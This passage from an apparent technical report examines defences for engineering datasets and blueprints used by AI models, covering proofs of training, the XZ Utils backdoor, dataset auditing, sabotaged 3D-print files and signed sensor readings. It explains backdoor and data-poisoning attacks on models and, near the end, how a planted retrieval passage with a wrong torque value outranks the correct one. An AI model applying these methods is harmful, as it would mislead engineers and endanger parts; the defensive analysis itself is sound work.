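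Proving the training of a whole model is even harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network, and describes the same approach as impractical for large language models.

In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This doesn't prove which data trained the model, although the paper's full title calls it a "proof of training". For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds on 512 tokens, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Neither time depends on how long the training was, because the proof doesn't cover training. A backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

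A buyer who relies on any of these proofs must trust the cryptography and the software, though not a chip maker. In the rewritten version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues worked with, the checker accepted altered weights because the code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim. zkLLM proves a model's answers rather than its training.

### From a bad output back to the data

Suppose a circuit model writes a faulty counter, and the developer wants to know which training files caused it. Influence functions estimate how much the model's error would change if one example counted for slightly more in training. The estimate for example *z* is

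influence = −*g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g_z*

where *g* is the slope of the error on the outputs being investigated, *g_z* is the slope of the error on the example, and *H* describes how those slopes change as the weights move. An example scores highly if training on it pushes the weights in a direction that affects the outputs in question.

Xu and colleagues used influence scores to estimate how much each data source had helped, working with very small datasets and a simple text classifier. They averaged the scores of up to five documents per source. In several subject areas, the scores correlated negatively with the measured benefit, so they tended to rank useful sources below less useful ones. They suspect the datasets were too small for reliable estimates. They weren't looking for poisoned data, so the result is only a warning against relying on influence scores alone.

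A slower method is to retrain the model without one source and see whether the fault disappears. If one of 16 suppliers provided all the poison, the developer could identify it in four rounds by leaving out half of the remaining suspects each time. This fails if two suppliers each provided enough poison to plant the backdoor, because removing only one of them would leave the backdoor in place. The developer also has to know about the fault already, which for a backdoor usually means having found the trigger.

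### Faithful training on poisoned data

Even a perfect proof shows only that the model learned from the files the developer committed to. If somebody had already poisoned those files, as with Dahme's truck labels or Liu and Liang's relinked solutions, the proof would still pass.

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been trained. In Akgül and colleagues' method, the hash of the starting weights identifies that model but doesn't show what data it was trained on, so a developer can prove every fine-tuning step and still pass on a backdoor that the starting model already had.

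A company may want a zero-knowledge proof because its drawings and test results are confidential, but the proof also hides those files from a buyer who needs to inspect them for poison. The buyer could ask an independent auditor to examine the dataset and sign its Merkle root. The proof would then show that the model was trained on the files the auditor examined, but the buyer would still depend on the auditor to recognise any poisoned files.

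## What can audits of open-source contributions catch?

When a trusted contributor signs a harmful file, its hash, signature and log entry are all genuine, so no cryptographic check will stop it and somebody has to review the content. Software projects have reviewed strangers' contributions for decades, and two well-known cases show some of what reviewers catch and miss.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools widely used on Linux. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, announced on 29 March that the project's latest releases contained a backdoor, here meaning hidden program code rather than a fault learned by a model. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the attacker run any command through SSH, the standard service for remote logins, without logging in.

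The attacker had spent more than a year earning the necessary access. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project the first of several harmless patches, or proposed changes. Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid hobby and had little time for it. In the spring of 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about the slow progress and pressed him to hand the project over to someone else. Many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, so they were probably fakes. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's files directly, and published their first release in March 2023.

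In February 2024, Jia Tan hid the backdoor inside binary files that the project used for testing. According to a repository note written long before Jia Tan arrived, many such files had no readable source, so nobody was likely to examine new ones closely. An altered build script, which was in the release archive but not in the public repository, added the backdoor when Linux distributions built their packages. Release archives normally contain extra build files, so one more didn't look suspicious.

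In *xz backdoor*, Collin (writing as Larhzu, 2024) confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the bad releases. Persson wrote on a mailing list that the package for Fedora, a Linux distribution, had included Jia Tan's public key since May 2023, so a signature check would have passed. The signature could not show whether the attack had been long prepared or somebody had stolen an honest developer's key and accounts, the two explanations Persson could think of.

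Freund found the backdoor because logins were using too much processor time and a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. By then, nearly five weeks after the first bad release, test versions of Debian and Fedora already contained the backdoor. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli write in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) that only luck and manual review have stopped the known attempts to plant such backdoors in widely used projects.

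### The "hypocrite commits" study

A hypocrite commit is a small patch that appears to fix a minor problem but introduces a worse one. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota studied whether reviewers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, would notice such patches. In August 2020, they sent some to the kernel's developers under false names.

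According to Wu and Lu, maintainers approved three faulty patches by email, and the researchers revealed the faults before anyone applied them. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) instead counts four patches, one of them valid, and maintains that none got past review. Even if Wu and Lu's version is right, three patches are too few to estimate how often review fails.

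Their study of past bugs is more useful. They collected cases from January 2015 to August 2020 in which a patch made the kernel use memory that it had already released. They then calculated

catch rate = caught in review ÷ (caught in review + missed)

Reviewers' baseline catch rate was 56.6%, compared with 19.4% for bugs that depend on the timing of operations running at once. Wu and Lu call these figures upper bounds because some missed bugs remain undiscovered. They are probably right, but reviewers may also reject bad patches without recording the bugs, which would make the true rates higher. The figures don't measure how well reviewers catch deliberate faults, though an attacker could choose the kind that reviewers find hardest to catch.

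The experiment caused an outcry. A group of academics and security professionals had already written to the conference that accepted the paper, objecting that the study had experimented on the developers (*Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*). The university's ethics board had ruled that the study was not research on humans. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper in April 2021, accepting that they should have involved the kernel community from the start and had wasted its effort without its knowledge or permission.

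In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the University of Minnesota patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. Another replied that somebody senior authorises those tests, and that employees have usually agreed to terms that cover them. The reply is convincing. By the same reasoning, a project could test its reviewers properly if its leaders approved planted faults in advance and made sure that none reached a release.

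The kernel's maintainers then had to check the university's other contributions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, they re-examined 435 changes. They found that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, and later changes had already fixed another 25. The rest were mostly obsolete or older than the research group. A commenter on LWN counted 85 developers thanked for this work in the final report.

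About 15% of the University of Minnesota's changes contained mistakes, although the university insists that its researchers submitted them in good faith. Machek (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, objected that kernel developers had wrongly accused the university of further deception in 2021 and asked whether they owed it an apology. Auditors who find a fault should be careful before calling it an attack.

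### Why datasets are harder to review

The XZ test files were in effect a small dataset. They were binary files that people had good reason not to read, and they were accepted from a known contributor. A solver archive consists almost entirely of such files.

A kernel patch is usually short enough for a reviewer to read every line. Wu and Lu found that small patches, which changed fewer than 30 lines, still caused 9.8% of the known vulnerabilities they could trace, including one that stayed in the kernel for five years. A dataset update, by contrast, may add thousands of files, each with a million numbers, and a reviewer who opened one would see nothing that looked like a mistake.

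Poisoned data also produces fewer accidental clues. The XZ backdoor had to run on Freund's computer, where it used time and memory that he could measure. A wrong viscosity or a relabelled truck takes no longer to process than a correct one. Repair is also harder, because a developer who finds poisoned data after training usually has to retrain the model, whereas Linux distributions could replace the bad XZ release with an older one.

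Datasets are easier to audit than kernel code in one respect. An auditor can often check a solver entry or a circuit on its own, whereas Wu and Lu blame many missed kernel bugs on interactions with distant parts of the code. Checking entries one at a time doesn't catch correctly labelled poisons, though, because the fault is a pattern across thousands of entries.

### Contributors and reviewers

An audit should first check how old the contributor's account is, what else it has contributed, and whether anyone can confirm who owns it. Git, the system that most open-source projects use to record changes, accepts whatever name and email address the contributor enters, so the auditor should check a claimed history against signed commits or the hosting site's own records. The auditor should also look up the contributor's supporters, since several of Jia Tan's had no other online presence.

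Wu and Lu recommend verifying contributors' identities and making them promise not to introduce bugs on purpose. A promise would hardly deter an attacker. Identity checks would make throwaway accounts like those in their experiment less useful, but Jia Tan had a long record of good work.

A second person should approve every change, including those by maintainers. In June 2023, somebody called Hans Jansen sent XZ two patches that later helped the backdoor to work. Collin revised the final version and Jia Tan merged it, so two people had handled it, but one of them, Jia Tan, was the attacker. An honest reviewer can also miss things. A few days after the first bad release, a typing error disabled the project's use of a Linux security feature. The repository lists Collin as its committer, and the *Timeline* concludes that he probably overlooked the error.

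Sites that supply engineering data differ in how much they check contributions. Anyone with a Hugging Face account can publish a dataset without prior human review, and the owner decides whether to accept changes from other users. The site scans files for malware, but the scan won't find a wrong viscosity. Open hardware projects on GitHub generally handle proposed changes through pull requests, as software projects do. KiCad, a free program for designing circuit boards, also has written rules for its shared library of parts. Scripts check some of these rules, and volunteers review the contributions.

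### Machine-written contributions

AI coding agents have added to reviewers' work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with the agent Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of those written by humans. Pull requests that needed revision were changed to about the same extent in both groups.

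Later work is less reassuring about how much effort review takes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which machine-written code went through more rounds of review than human code. Many projects now allow AI assistance if contributors disclose it and a person takes responsibility. Projects with such policies see more disclosure and longer review discussions. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites evidence that agents write more redundant code than people do, which gives reviewers more to read.

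Neat formatting is now weak evidence that a change was made with care. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) notes that machine-written patches may look more regular but still raise concerns about hidden changes in behaviour. Records of past reviews may not help much either, because maintainers closed most rejected agent pull requests without commenting on the code, according to a study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026).

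This research covers only software, and none of it measures how often reviewers catch deliberate faults. It does suggest that a long record of useful contributions is weaker evidence of good faith than it was in 2022. Jia Tan needed about 14 months of skilled work to get direct access to XZ, and an attacker could now have an AI agent do much of that work in several projects at once.

### A summary of what changed

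Nobody can read a whole dataset update, so a program has to summarise it. The summary should count the entries added, altered or removed by each contributor and in each category. For each altered entry, it should list which fields changed.

Such a summary would have exposed Dahme's attack on the vehicle recordings. A table of old and new labels would contain a single line, "truck to car: 48", and the auditor would see that a quarter of the training trucks had been relabeled. In a solver archive, an entry would deserve the same attention if its solution had changed but its case and parameter had not.

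Auditors need to count removed records separately. Fendley and colleagues point out that researchers have paid little attention to poisoning by deletion. If someone removed every record of a pump failing at low flow, the remaining records would all be genuine and would pass any check of their content. Only a comparison with the earlier version would reveal the gap. A new dataset has no earlier version, so the auditor would have to compare it with the list of tests the laboratory carried out.

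### Units, conservation laws and design rules

NSA guidance advises developers to verify a dataset before ingesting it, exclude anything suspicious, and sign the dataset at that point. Automatic checks can do some of this for every entry.

The simplest check is for missing or mistaken units. If somebody reads a 50 mm bracket as 50 inches, it becomes 1.27 metres wide, which a limit on size would catch. Catching smaller errors requires comparing several related measurements. For example, the power a pump delivers to water equals the flow rate multiplied by the rise in pressure. Suppose a pump moves 0.02 cubic metres a second, raises the pressure by 5 bar (500,000 pascals), and draws 11.5 kilowatts. It delivers 10 kilowatts, so it is 87% efficient. If an attacker changes the pressure rise to 6 bar, the record implies 12 kilowatts of output, which is impossible because it is more than the pump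 draws. If the pump drew 16 kilowatts, the same change would raise its efficiency from 62.5% to 75%. Both figures are believable, so this check would miss the change.

Conservation laws can miss the faults that matter most. When dye spreads through a closed channel, the total amount stays the same at any diffusion rate, so a solution for the wrong rate passes the test. The height of the wave is more informative. For a single wave in a channel one unit long that starts at height *h₀* and has height *h* after time *t*, the diffusion rate is

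ν = ln(*h₀*/*h*) ÷ (4π²*t*)

A wave that keeps 96% of its height after 0.05 units of time has a rate of about 0.02, while one that keeps 21% has a rate of about 0.79. An auditor could therefore check every such entry against its stated rate of 0.02 without running a solver. The residual sweep recovers a parameter from a trained network, and this check applies the same idea to stored solutions. Turbulent flows have no formula this simple, but an auditor can often estimate a parameter by putting the stored fields into the governing equation.

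A program can check designs for wires that are too close together, walls that are too thin or circuits that fail to compile. It should also check for flaws that a design can have and still work. For example, a timing analysis would show that an adder is slower than the alternatives, and a minimum radius for inner corners would catch a bracket with a sharp inner corner. But somebody has to write those rules first, and an attacker who can read them can choose a flaw that they don't cover.

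### Outlier filters

An outlier filter removes entries that differ too much from the rest. The NSA recommends such filters, but they work badly against poisoned data that resembles ordinary data. Suppose healthy pumps give an average pressure of 5 bar with a standard deviation of 0.5 bar. A common rule discards readings more than three standard deviations from the average, so it would keep a false reading of 6 bar because it falls between 3.5 and 6.5 bar.

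A stricter limit of two standard deviations would flag readings of 6 bar or more, but it would also flag about 4.6% of genuine readings if they follow a normal distribution. In a million records, it would flag about 45,500 genuine ones along with 250 poisoned ones. Many of the genuine ones would come from pumps starting to fail, and those records are the most important for training a monitoring model.

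Filtering on how far a reading is from the value physics predicts works better. If flow and power predict pressure with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, a reading 1 bar too high is ten standard deviations off. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to alter all three measurements consistently.

Fendley and colleagues use the term input stealthiness for how well poisoned data escapes detection by an algorithm or a human reviewer. Experiments confirm that poisoned data can be hard to detect. SafeTune's filter for Verilog, which looks for malicious circuits rather than extreme values, barely reduced a backdoor's success rate. The poisoned chip layouts of Liu, Tan and colleagues blended in with clean ones, and the regression attacks designed to avoid detection got past existing defences.

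The NSA concedes that nobody can yet prescribe precise filtering methods, and that subtle edits can affect a model while looking valid to human reviewers. It also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, but experiments that Souly and colleagues published five months later give little reason to expect this to remove a backdoor.

### How many entries to read

A person can examine a random sample of the entries that pass the automatic checks. If a dataset has *N* entries, of which *K* are poisoned, and the reviewer recognises a share *r* of the poisoned entries they see, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is approximately

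*P* = 1 − (1 − *rK*/*N*)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that one randomly chosen entry doesn't reveal the poison. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that none of them does. With 250 poisoned entries in 1,000,000, and five minutes spent on each entry, the results are:

| Entries sampled | Reviewer recognises every poisoned entry | Reviewer recognises half | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
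| 1,000 | 22% | 12% | 83 hours |
| 10,000 | 92% | 71% | 833 hours |
| 12,000 | 95% | 78% | 1,000 hours |
| 24,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 2,000 hours |

Poisoned entries usually share the same fault, so a reviewer may recognise all of them or none. The column for a reviewer who recognises half of them applies only when the misses are random, for example because the reviewer is tired. If there is an even chance that the reviewer knows what to look for, checking a sample of 10,000 entries will find the poison only 46% of the time, and reading the whole dataset would not raise this above 50%. Two reviewers with different expertise may therefore do better than one who reads twice as many entries.

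The auditor could read more entries from contributors they don't know. Suppose 500 contributors supplied 2,000 entries each, and all 250 poisoned entries came from one of them. Reading 20 entries from each contributor would include at least one poisoned entry 93% of the time. If 50 of the contributors were newcomers, the auditor could instead read 180 entries from each newcomer and two from everyone else, for about the same total. This sample would almost certainly include a poisoned entry if the poisoner were a newcomer, but would include one only 23% of the time if the poisoner were an established contributor, as Jia Tan would have been.

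The maintainer should commit to the dataset's contents by publishing a Merkle root before anyone chooses the audit sample. Otherwise an insider could replace the selected entries with clean ones.

Deleting only the poisoned entries found in a sample would leave nearly all the poison in place, since a sample of 10,000 would contain two or three of the 250 poisoned entries on average. If 1% of honest entries also contained mistakes, the same sample would include about 100 of those. To find the remaining poison, the auditor has to work out what the faulty entries have in common, such as a contributor, a date or an unusual feature, and search the whole dataset for it.

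### Re-running the solver

For simulations, a solver can check the sample in place of a human reviewer. The auditor runs the solver from the stored field with the intended parameter and compares the result with the stored one. The auditor has to allow for rounding differences between machines, but those are tiny compared with the faults that Liu and Liang planted.

The number of runs an auditor needs depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned. On Burgers' equation, Liu and Liang planted a backdoor with 50 bad pairs among 1,000. Re-running 59 randomly chosen pairs would give an auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one bad pair, with about 6% of the computation needed for the whole set. If 250 pairs in a million were bad, the auditor would need about 12,000 runs for the same chance. At one hour each, those runs would take 500 days on a single machine, though many machines could share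 the work.

Re-running a computation can detect a wrong solution but not poisoned data whose labels are correct. The auditor also needs a solver from a trusted source, because a fault in the laboratory's own solver would produce the same wrong answer.

### Rebuilding from source

An auditor can rebuild the dataset from the original files and compare the result with the published version. For XZ, the comparison would have revealed a build script that was in the release archive but not in the repository. On 28 March 2024, the day before the public announcement, Arch Linux switched to building its package from the repository. The repository also contained the binary test files, but Larhzu explains that they were harmless without the script.

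A rebuild would also catch someone who relinks a laboratory's solutions while packaging them. It works only if the maintainer has kept the original files, the conversion programs and their settings, because otherwise harmless differences could hide an important one. If a language model wrote part of the dataset, as in OpenRTLSet, running the model again may produce different descriptions. The maintainer should therefore save the model's original output and treat it as a source file, which somebody must also review.

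## How can a blueprint be checked before a model or a machine uses it?

A blueprint is any file that specifies how to make a part, such as a drawing, a CAD model or a machine's toolpath. Even if an auditor approves a blueprint when it enters an archive, someone can alter it on the way to a printer, a milling machine or an AI model. A signature check just before use would catch the change, but only if the signature covers the file being used. In manufacturing it often doesn't, because the machine rarely works from the file that the designer signed.

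### From CAD model to toolpath

Suppose a designer draws a bracket with a 10 mm bolt hole and signs the CAD file, which describes the hole as an exact cylinder. 3D printing software usually works from a mesh in the STL format instead. Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues (2026), in *SAMS*, describe an STL file as essentially a list of triangles, each with three corner points and an arrow that shows which side faces outwards. If the export program replaces the circle with 32 straight edges, the middle of each edge lies inside the true circle by

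5 × (1 − cos(180° ÷ 32)) ≈ 0.024 mm

This rarely matters for a bolt hole. But the mesh is a new file with a new hash, so the designer's signature doesn't cover it.

A program called a slicer then cuts the mesh into layers and writes the toolpath, usually in a language called G-code. If the bracket is 30 mm high and each layer is 0.3 mm thick, the printer lays down 100 layers. Ghazi Asgar, Reddy and Bukkapatnam (2025) explain in *Never Trust the Manufacturer, Never Trust the Client* that the designer should choose settings that affect strength, such as how densely to fill the inside, while the manufacturer chooses the temperature and the nozzle. Each combination of settings gives a different toolpath, so the designer can't sign them all in advance.

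Each conversion therefore needs its own attestation to link the new file to the old one:

| File | Who makes it | What the signed statement should contain |
|---|---|---|
| CAD model | Designer | Hash of the model, part number, revision |
| Mesh | Designer's export program | Hashes of the CAD model and the mesh, program version, units, permitted deviation from curved surfaces |
| Toolpath | Manufacturer's slicer | Hashes of the mesh and the toolpath, slicer version, all settings, intended machine |

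The units are in the table because an STL file doesn't record them. With these statements, the manufacturer can trace a toolpath back to the designer's model. An inspector can also run the same slicer with the same settings and see whether it produces the same toolpath.

### The propeller experiment

In *dr0wned*, Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2016) carried out what they call the first complete attack of this kind, from breaking into a computer to destroying a machine. They played both the attacker and the victim, a hobbyist who printed spare propellers for a drone and used the same computer for email. The victim opened a phishing email's attachment, which was disguised as a PDF and gave the attacker control of the computer. The attacker then replaced the propeller's design file with an altered copy that would produce a weaker propeller.

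The weaker design took several attempts. Drilling holes in a finished propeller made little difference, because round holes can spread stress rather than concentrate it. Gaps inside the design worked better, but the propeller broke within seconds if they were too large. The final version looked normal from the outside.

In the laboratory, a propeller printed from the original design ran at more than 15,000 rpm for over five minutes. An altered one broke at 10,457 rpm after about ten seconds. The team then flew the drone with one altered propeller and three normal ones. The altered propeller broke 1 minute 43 seconds into the flight, during the fourth rapid climb, and the fall destroyed a motor and the camera.

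If the designer had signed the file and the slicer had checked the signature, the slicer would have rejected the substituted file. But the attacker controlled the computer that ran the slicer, and could have turned off the check or altered the toolpath afterwards. A printer that checked a signature on the toolpath would be safer. The slicing and the signing key would then have to be on a separate computer that nobody used for email, because an attacker who controlled that computer could sign a false toolpath.

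### Altered toolpaths

Sometimes a manufacturer receives only a toolpath and has no original to compare it with. *Needle in a Haystack* (Beckwith, Naicker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a defender could still find altered files. One team of the researchers altered a few toolpaths to weaken the printed part, and the other team had to find those toolpaths without seeing the design.

Each set of files contained rotated copies of a single part. The smaller set had 180 toolpaths for a test bar, of which the attackers altered two. The larger set had 4,320 toolpaths for a bracket, of which they altered 60, ten by each of six methods. Five methods left out material at many points in the middle half of the file, and the sixth halved the amount of plastic everywhere.

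The defenders found both altered files in the smaller set by counting each file's commands to move while laying plastic. In the larger set, they also counted moves without plastic, which led them to 30 altered files. They found another 20 because those files gave the amount of plastic to an unusual number of decimal places. That made 50 of the 60 altered files, with no false alarms. An automatic clustering method found only 35 and wrongly flagged seven good files.

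The defenders missed all ten files with half the plastic because the change was uniform, so nothing in the file stood out. Earlier work had found this the easiest alteration to notice in a finished part. It would also be easy to find in the toolpath if the designer supplied the part's volume. A solid bracket of 50,000 mm³ needs about 20.8 metres of filament 1.75 mm thick, so a toolpath that used 10.4 metres would be wrong. Checking the total filament would miss some of the other alterations, in which the printer skipped plastic in one place and laid the missing amount in another.

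The result of 50 out of 60 is probably too optimistic for a real workshop. A more careful attacker would have written the usual number of decimal places, and a workshop that prints unrelated parts does not have thousands of similar files to compare against.

### Recent work on design files

Checking the mesh avoids wasting plastic and machine time on a bad part. Roscoe and colleagues point out that slicers mostly repair simple errors, such as a triangle that faces the wrong way, and don't look for structural weaknesses. An attacker can hide an empty space inside a part by adding as few as four triangles, which hardly changes the file size.

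SAMS, the team's software, treats the triangles as a network and links any two that share an edge. A checking program can start at one triangle on the outer surface and mark every triangle it can reach through these links. If the part contains a closed empty space, the triangles around that space don't connect to the outer surface, so they remain unmarked. A separate surface isn't proof of sabotage, because designers also make parts hollow on purpose and put several parts in one file. The program can list the separate surfaces so that an engineer can compare them with the design. A notch cut into the outer surface would not appear in that list, because its triangles connect to the rest.

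Ghazi Asgar and colleagues designed a system for customers who worry that manufacturers will copy their designs, and for manufacturers who worry that a customer's G-code could damage their machines. The customer cuts the mesh into horizontal slices and sends one at a time. The manufacturer converts each slice to G-code, prints it and asks for the next, so it never runs the customer's G-code. The manufacturer is supposed to delete each slice after printing it.

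This makes some attacks on the machine harder, but it also prevents the manufacturer from examining the whole part before printing begins. Someone who altered a slice in transit could still weaken the part. The customer could prevent this by signing one Merkle root for all 100 slices of the bracket and sending an inclusion proof of seven hashes with each slice. Each leaf should include the slice's number so that nobody can change the order.

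### Signatures inside engineering files

A STEP file can hold signatures alongside the CAD model. The third edition of the format's standard, ISO 10303-21, added a section for them. ISO published that edition in March 2016 and confirmed in 2022 that it was still current (ISO, 2016).

NIST gives examples of two kinds of signature for STEP files. One covers only the design, and the other covers the design and an earlier signature. Suppose a designer signs the bracket, a stress engineer checks and signs it, and a release manager approves and signs it. If the manager's signature also covers the engineer's, nobody can remove the engineer's signature without invalidating the manager's. Another NIST example, a STEP file for a naval ship part, includes records of its verification, release and revision.

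The signer's certificate can go inside the file as well. *Embedding X.509 Digital Certificates in Three-Dimensional Models for Authentication, Authorization, and Traceability* (Hedberg, Krima and Camelio, 2016) does this with X.509, the certificate format that also identifies secure websites. Krima and Hedberg released a standalone toolkit and a demonstration program the same year. The first version could sign and check STEP files, G-code, PDFs, 3D PDFs and a format for inspection results. It did not support STL, so a company that wanted to sign the mesh would have needed a separate signature file.

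A CAD model may also depend on files that its signature doesn't cover, such as a separate file for each bolt in a pump. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for exchanging data between industrial machines, requires at least one signature on a type of package called a Descriptor. The signature covers the files inside the package and any links to outside files, but not the contents of those outside files. Someone could therefore replace a linked drawing without invalidating the signature. The Foundation says linked files should have their own signatures. A package could also list their hashes, which would identify the exact version of each file.

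### A ledger for printed parts

*Additive OS* (Diewald, 2021) describes a ledger for 3D printing that uses Ethereum, a public blockchain. A small program on the blockchain lists each project's files, with each file's hash and the account that approved it. The designs are stored elsewhere. A manufacturer who receives a turbine blade design can compare its hash with the one on the list, which would expose a substitution like the one in the propeller experiment.

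Another program records licences. Each licence lists the designer's and the manufacturer's accounts, the hash of the design and the number of parts that the manufacturer may print. After each print, the manufacturer records the operator and the hash of the machine's report. The part can carry a code that links to this entry, so a customer can check that the part came from a licensed print.

The program won't record more prints than the licence allows, but it can't stop a printer from making more. A dishonest manufacturer could also re-export the design, which would give it a new hash with no link to the licence. Customers would notice only if they insisted on a valid code for every part.

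Diewald chose a public blockchain so that regulators and later buyers could check the entries without relying on one company's records. For a designer with a few regular manufacturers, a signed file and an ordinary transparency log would probably be enough.

### What manufacturers use

Manufacturers have had the means to sign design files for a decade, but it isn't clear how many do. Ghazi Asgar and colleagues say that customers currently send the whole STL file to the manufacturer, who slices it, and they don't mention signing as a step. Hedberg, Krima and Camelio wrote in *Method for enabling a root of trust in support of product-data certification* (2019) that other companies reusing a 3D model didn't trust its quality because they couldn't verify its history. Departments also often had to rework one another's files, and the old signature doesn't cover the reworked file.

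Larger companies have experimented with ledgers. According to Diewald, GE Additive applied for a patent in 2018 on a system that confirms, before printing, that nobody has altered the build file or the batch of material. GE and Microsoft worked on a private version of Ethereum to track aircraft engine parts. Diewald also cites a survey in which some designers preferred to post a physical part to an outside firm rather than share the CAD file, because they were worried about theft, which a signature does not prevent.

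In its guidance, the electronics trade association IPC tells suppliers to attach a digital certificate to each shipment and to pass on all the certificates they received from their own suppliers. These certificates help a buyer trace a component, but they cover shipped products, not the design files used to make them.

### How a blueprint reaches a model

An engineer can give a language model a blueprint by attaching it to a question. In retrieval, a program finds the material instead. It splits a company's standards, drawings and manuals into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an engineer asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and adds the passages with the closest numbers to the prompt.

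Suppose the numbers for a question about tightening a bolt are (0.8, 0.6), and those for the correct passage in the company's standard are (0.6, 0.8). The program measures closeness by multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results, which gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An attacker who can add a document to the collection writes a passage that repeats the likely question and then gives a torque 50% too high. Its numbers are the same as the question's, so it scores 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 and ranks first. If the program selects only one passage, the model doesn't receive the correct value.

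A large collection gives little protection, because the attacker only has to outrank the few passages that answer the same question. If the program selects five passages, the attacker can write five. The model gives the wrong answer as soon as the document enters the collection, without further training. The fault is easier to repair than a backdoor, because deleting the document keeps it out of future answers.

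### Checking a blueprint at load time

A company can stop unapproved documents from reaching the model by checking each one as it loads. The checking program would work like this:

1. Read the file once and calculate its hash.
2. Check the signature and confirm that the signer's certificate was valid when they signed.
3. Look up the part number in the company's release register and confirm that this revision is the right one for the job.
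4. Confirm that the signer had the authority to approve this kind of document.
5. Repeat these checks for every file that the document refers to.
6. Pass the same copy to the model, without reading the file from disk again.
7. Record the hash with the question, the model's version and the answer.

The program shouldn't read the file again in step 6, because an attacker could replace it after the check. Beckwith and colleagues also warn that someone can alter a toolpath before it is signed or after its signature is verified. A printer or milling machine can use nearly the same procedure, with a record of the finished part in place of the answer.

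Step 4 prevents an employee with a valid certificate for maintenance notes from approving a bolt standard. In the retrieval example, the attacker's document would fail at step 2 or step 4, unless the attacker had stolen an approver's key.

The signature covers the whole standard, but in retrieval the model receives only a passage from it. The program that splits the document should therefore sign a list of the passages' hashes along with the hash of the original. The company also has to protect the lists of numbers used to find passages, since someone who changed them could hide the correct passage without changing its text.

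If a standard later turns out to contain a false torque value, the company can search the record from step 7 for the standard's hash and find every answer that relied on that document. The record doesn't show whether the model used the document correctly, since a model can read a genuine drawing and still give the wrong dimension.

### False readings in a heat exchanger

Surrogate models often take their inputs from sensors, and an attacker can alter those readings without touching the training data. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (March 2026) studied this with four surrogates trained on 1,236 simulations of a heat exchanger of a kind relevant to advanced nuclear reactors. Each surrogate takes 102 inputs (the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points) and predicts the pressure and velocity at 3,977 points.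 On unaltered test cases, the average error was between 1.3% and 1.5%.

A search program then looked for the most damaging changes to one, three, five or ten inputs. It could replace an input only with a value within one standard deviation of the training average. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the surrogate, only to try inputs and watch the outputs, and each attack took about two minutes. The table shows how often the prediction changed by more than 30%:

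| Surrogate | One input altered | Three inputs altered | Ten inputs altered | Largest change in any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 62.8% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 37.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, changing fewer than 1% of the inputs caused the errors of 37% to 63%. With 102 inputs, one altered input is the most that stays under 1%, and no attack on a single input changed the prediction by more than 40%. The 63% result needed at least three altered inputs, and the 48% result needed at least five.

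"Error" here means any change from the surrogate's original prediction. If an attacker raises the inlet speed in the data, the predicted pressure should change, so part of the measured error may be a correct prediction for the false speed. A more accurate surrogate wouldn't remove that part of the error, which would still mislead an operator.

The attacks may also be easier to detect than the abstract suggests. S-DeepONet reads the 100 heat values in order, and the last few affect its output most, so attacks on its heat values concentrated there. In these simulations, the heat follows a curve that falls almost to zero at both ends of the wall, so the last three values should be well under 2,000 watts per square metre. The search program could replace them only with values above 6,000. A monitor that allows the same range at every point would accept these replacements, but one with a separate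 range for each point would probably reject them.

The researchers also tested a check that flags predictions more than three standard deviations from normal. It missed every successful attack that altered a single input. When three inputs were altered, it caught more than 70% of the successful attacks on each surrogate, and all of those on S-DeepONet. The attacks that caused the largest errors were therefore the easiest to catch.

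Random changes of the same size rarely had such large effects, so ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to cause them. Attacks that altered one input and were designed for S-DeepONet worked on the other surrogates only 2% to 6% of the time. An operator could run two surrogates of different designs and investigate when they disagree.

### Signed sensor readings

The researchers assumed that the attacker could change readings between the sensor and the surrogate. Signing each reading at the sensor would expose such changes. If the sensor also signed the time and a sequence number, an old reading sent again would be out of order, and a missing one would leave a gap in the sequence.

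But an attacker could still warm the fluid around a thermometer, and the sensor would sign the false temperature. A badly calibrated sensor would also sign its wrong readings. Many plants would have to calculate the heat at 100 points from fewer instruments, and an attacker who controlled that calculation could change the results after the signature check. So the program that does the calculation should also sign its output, and the surrogate should accept inputs only from that program.

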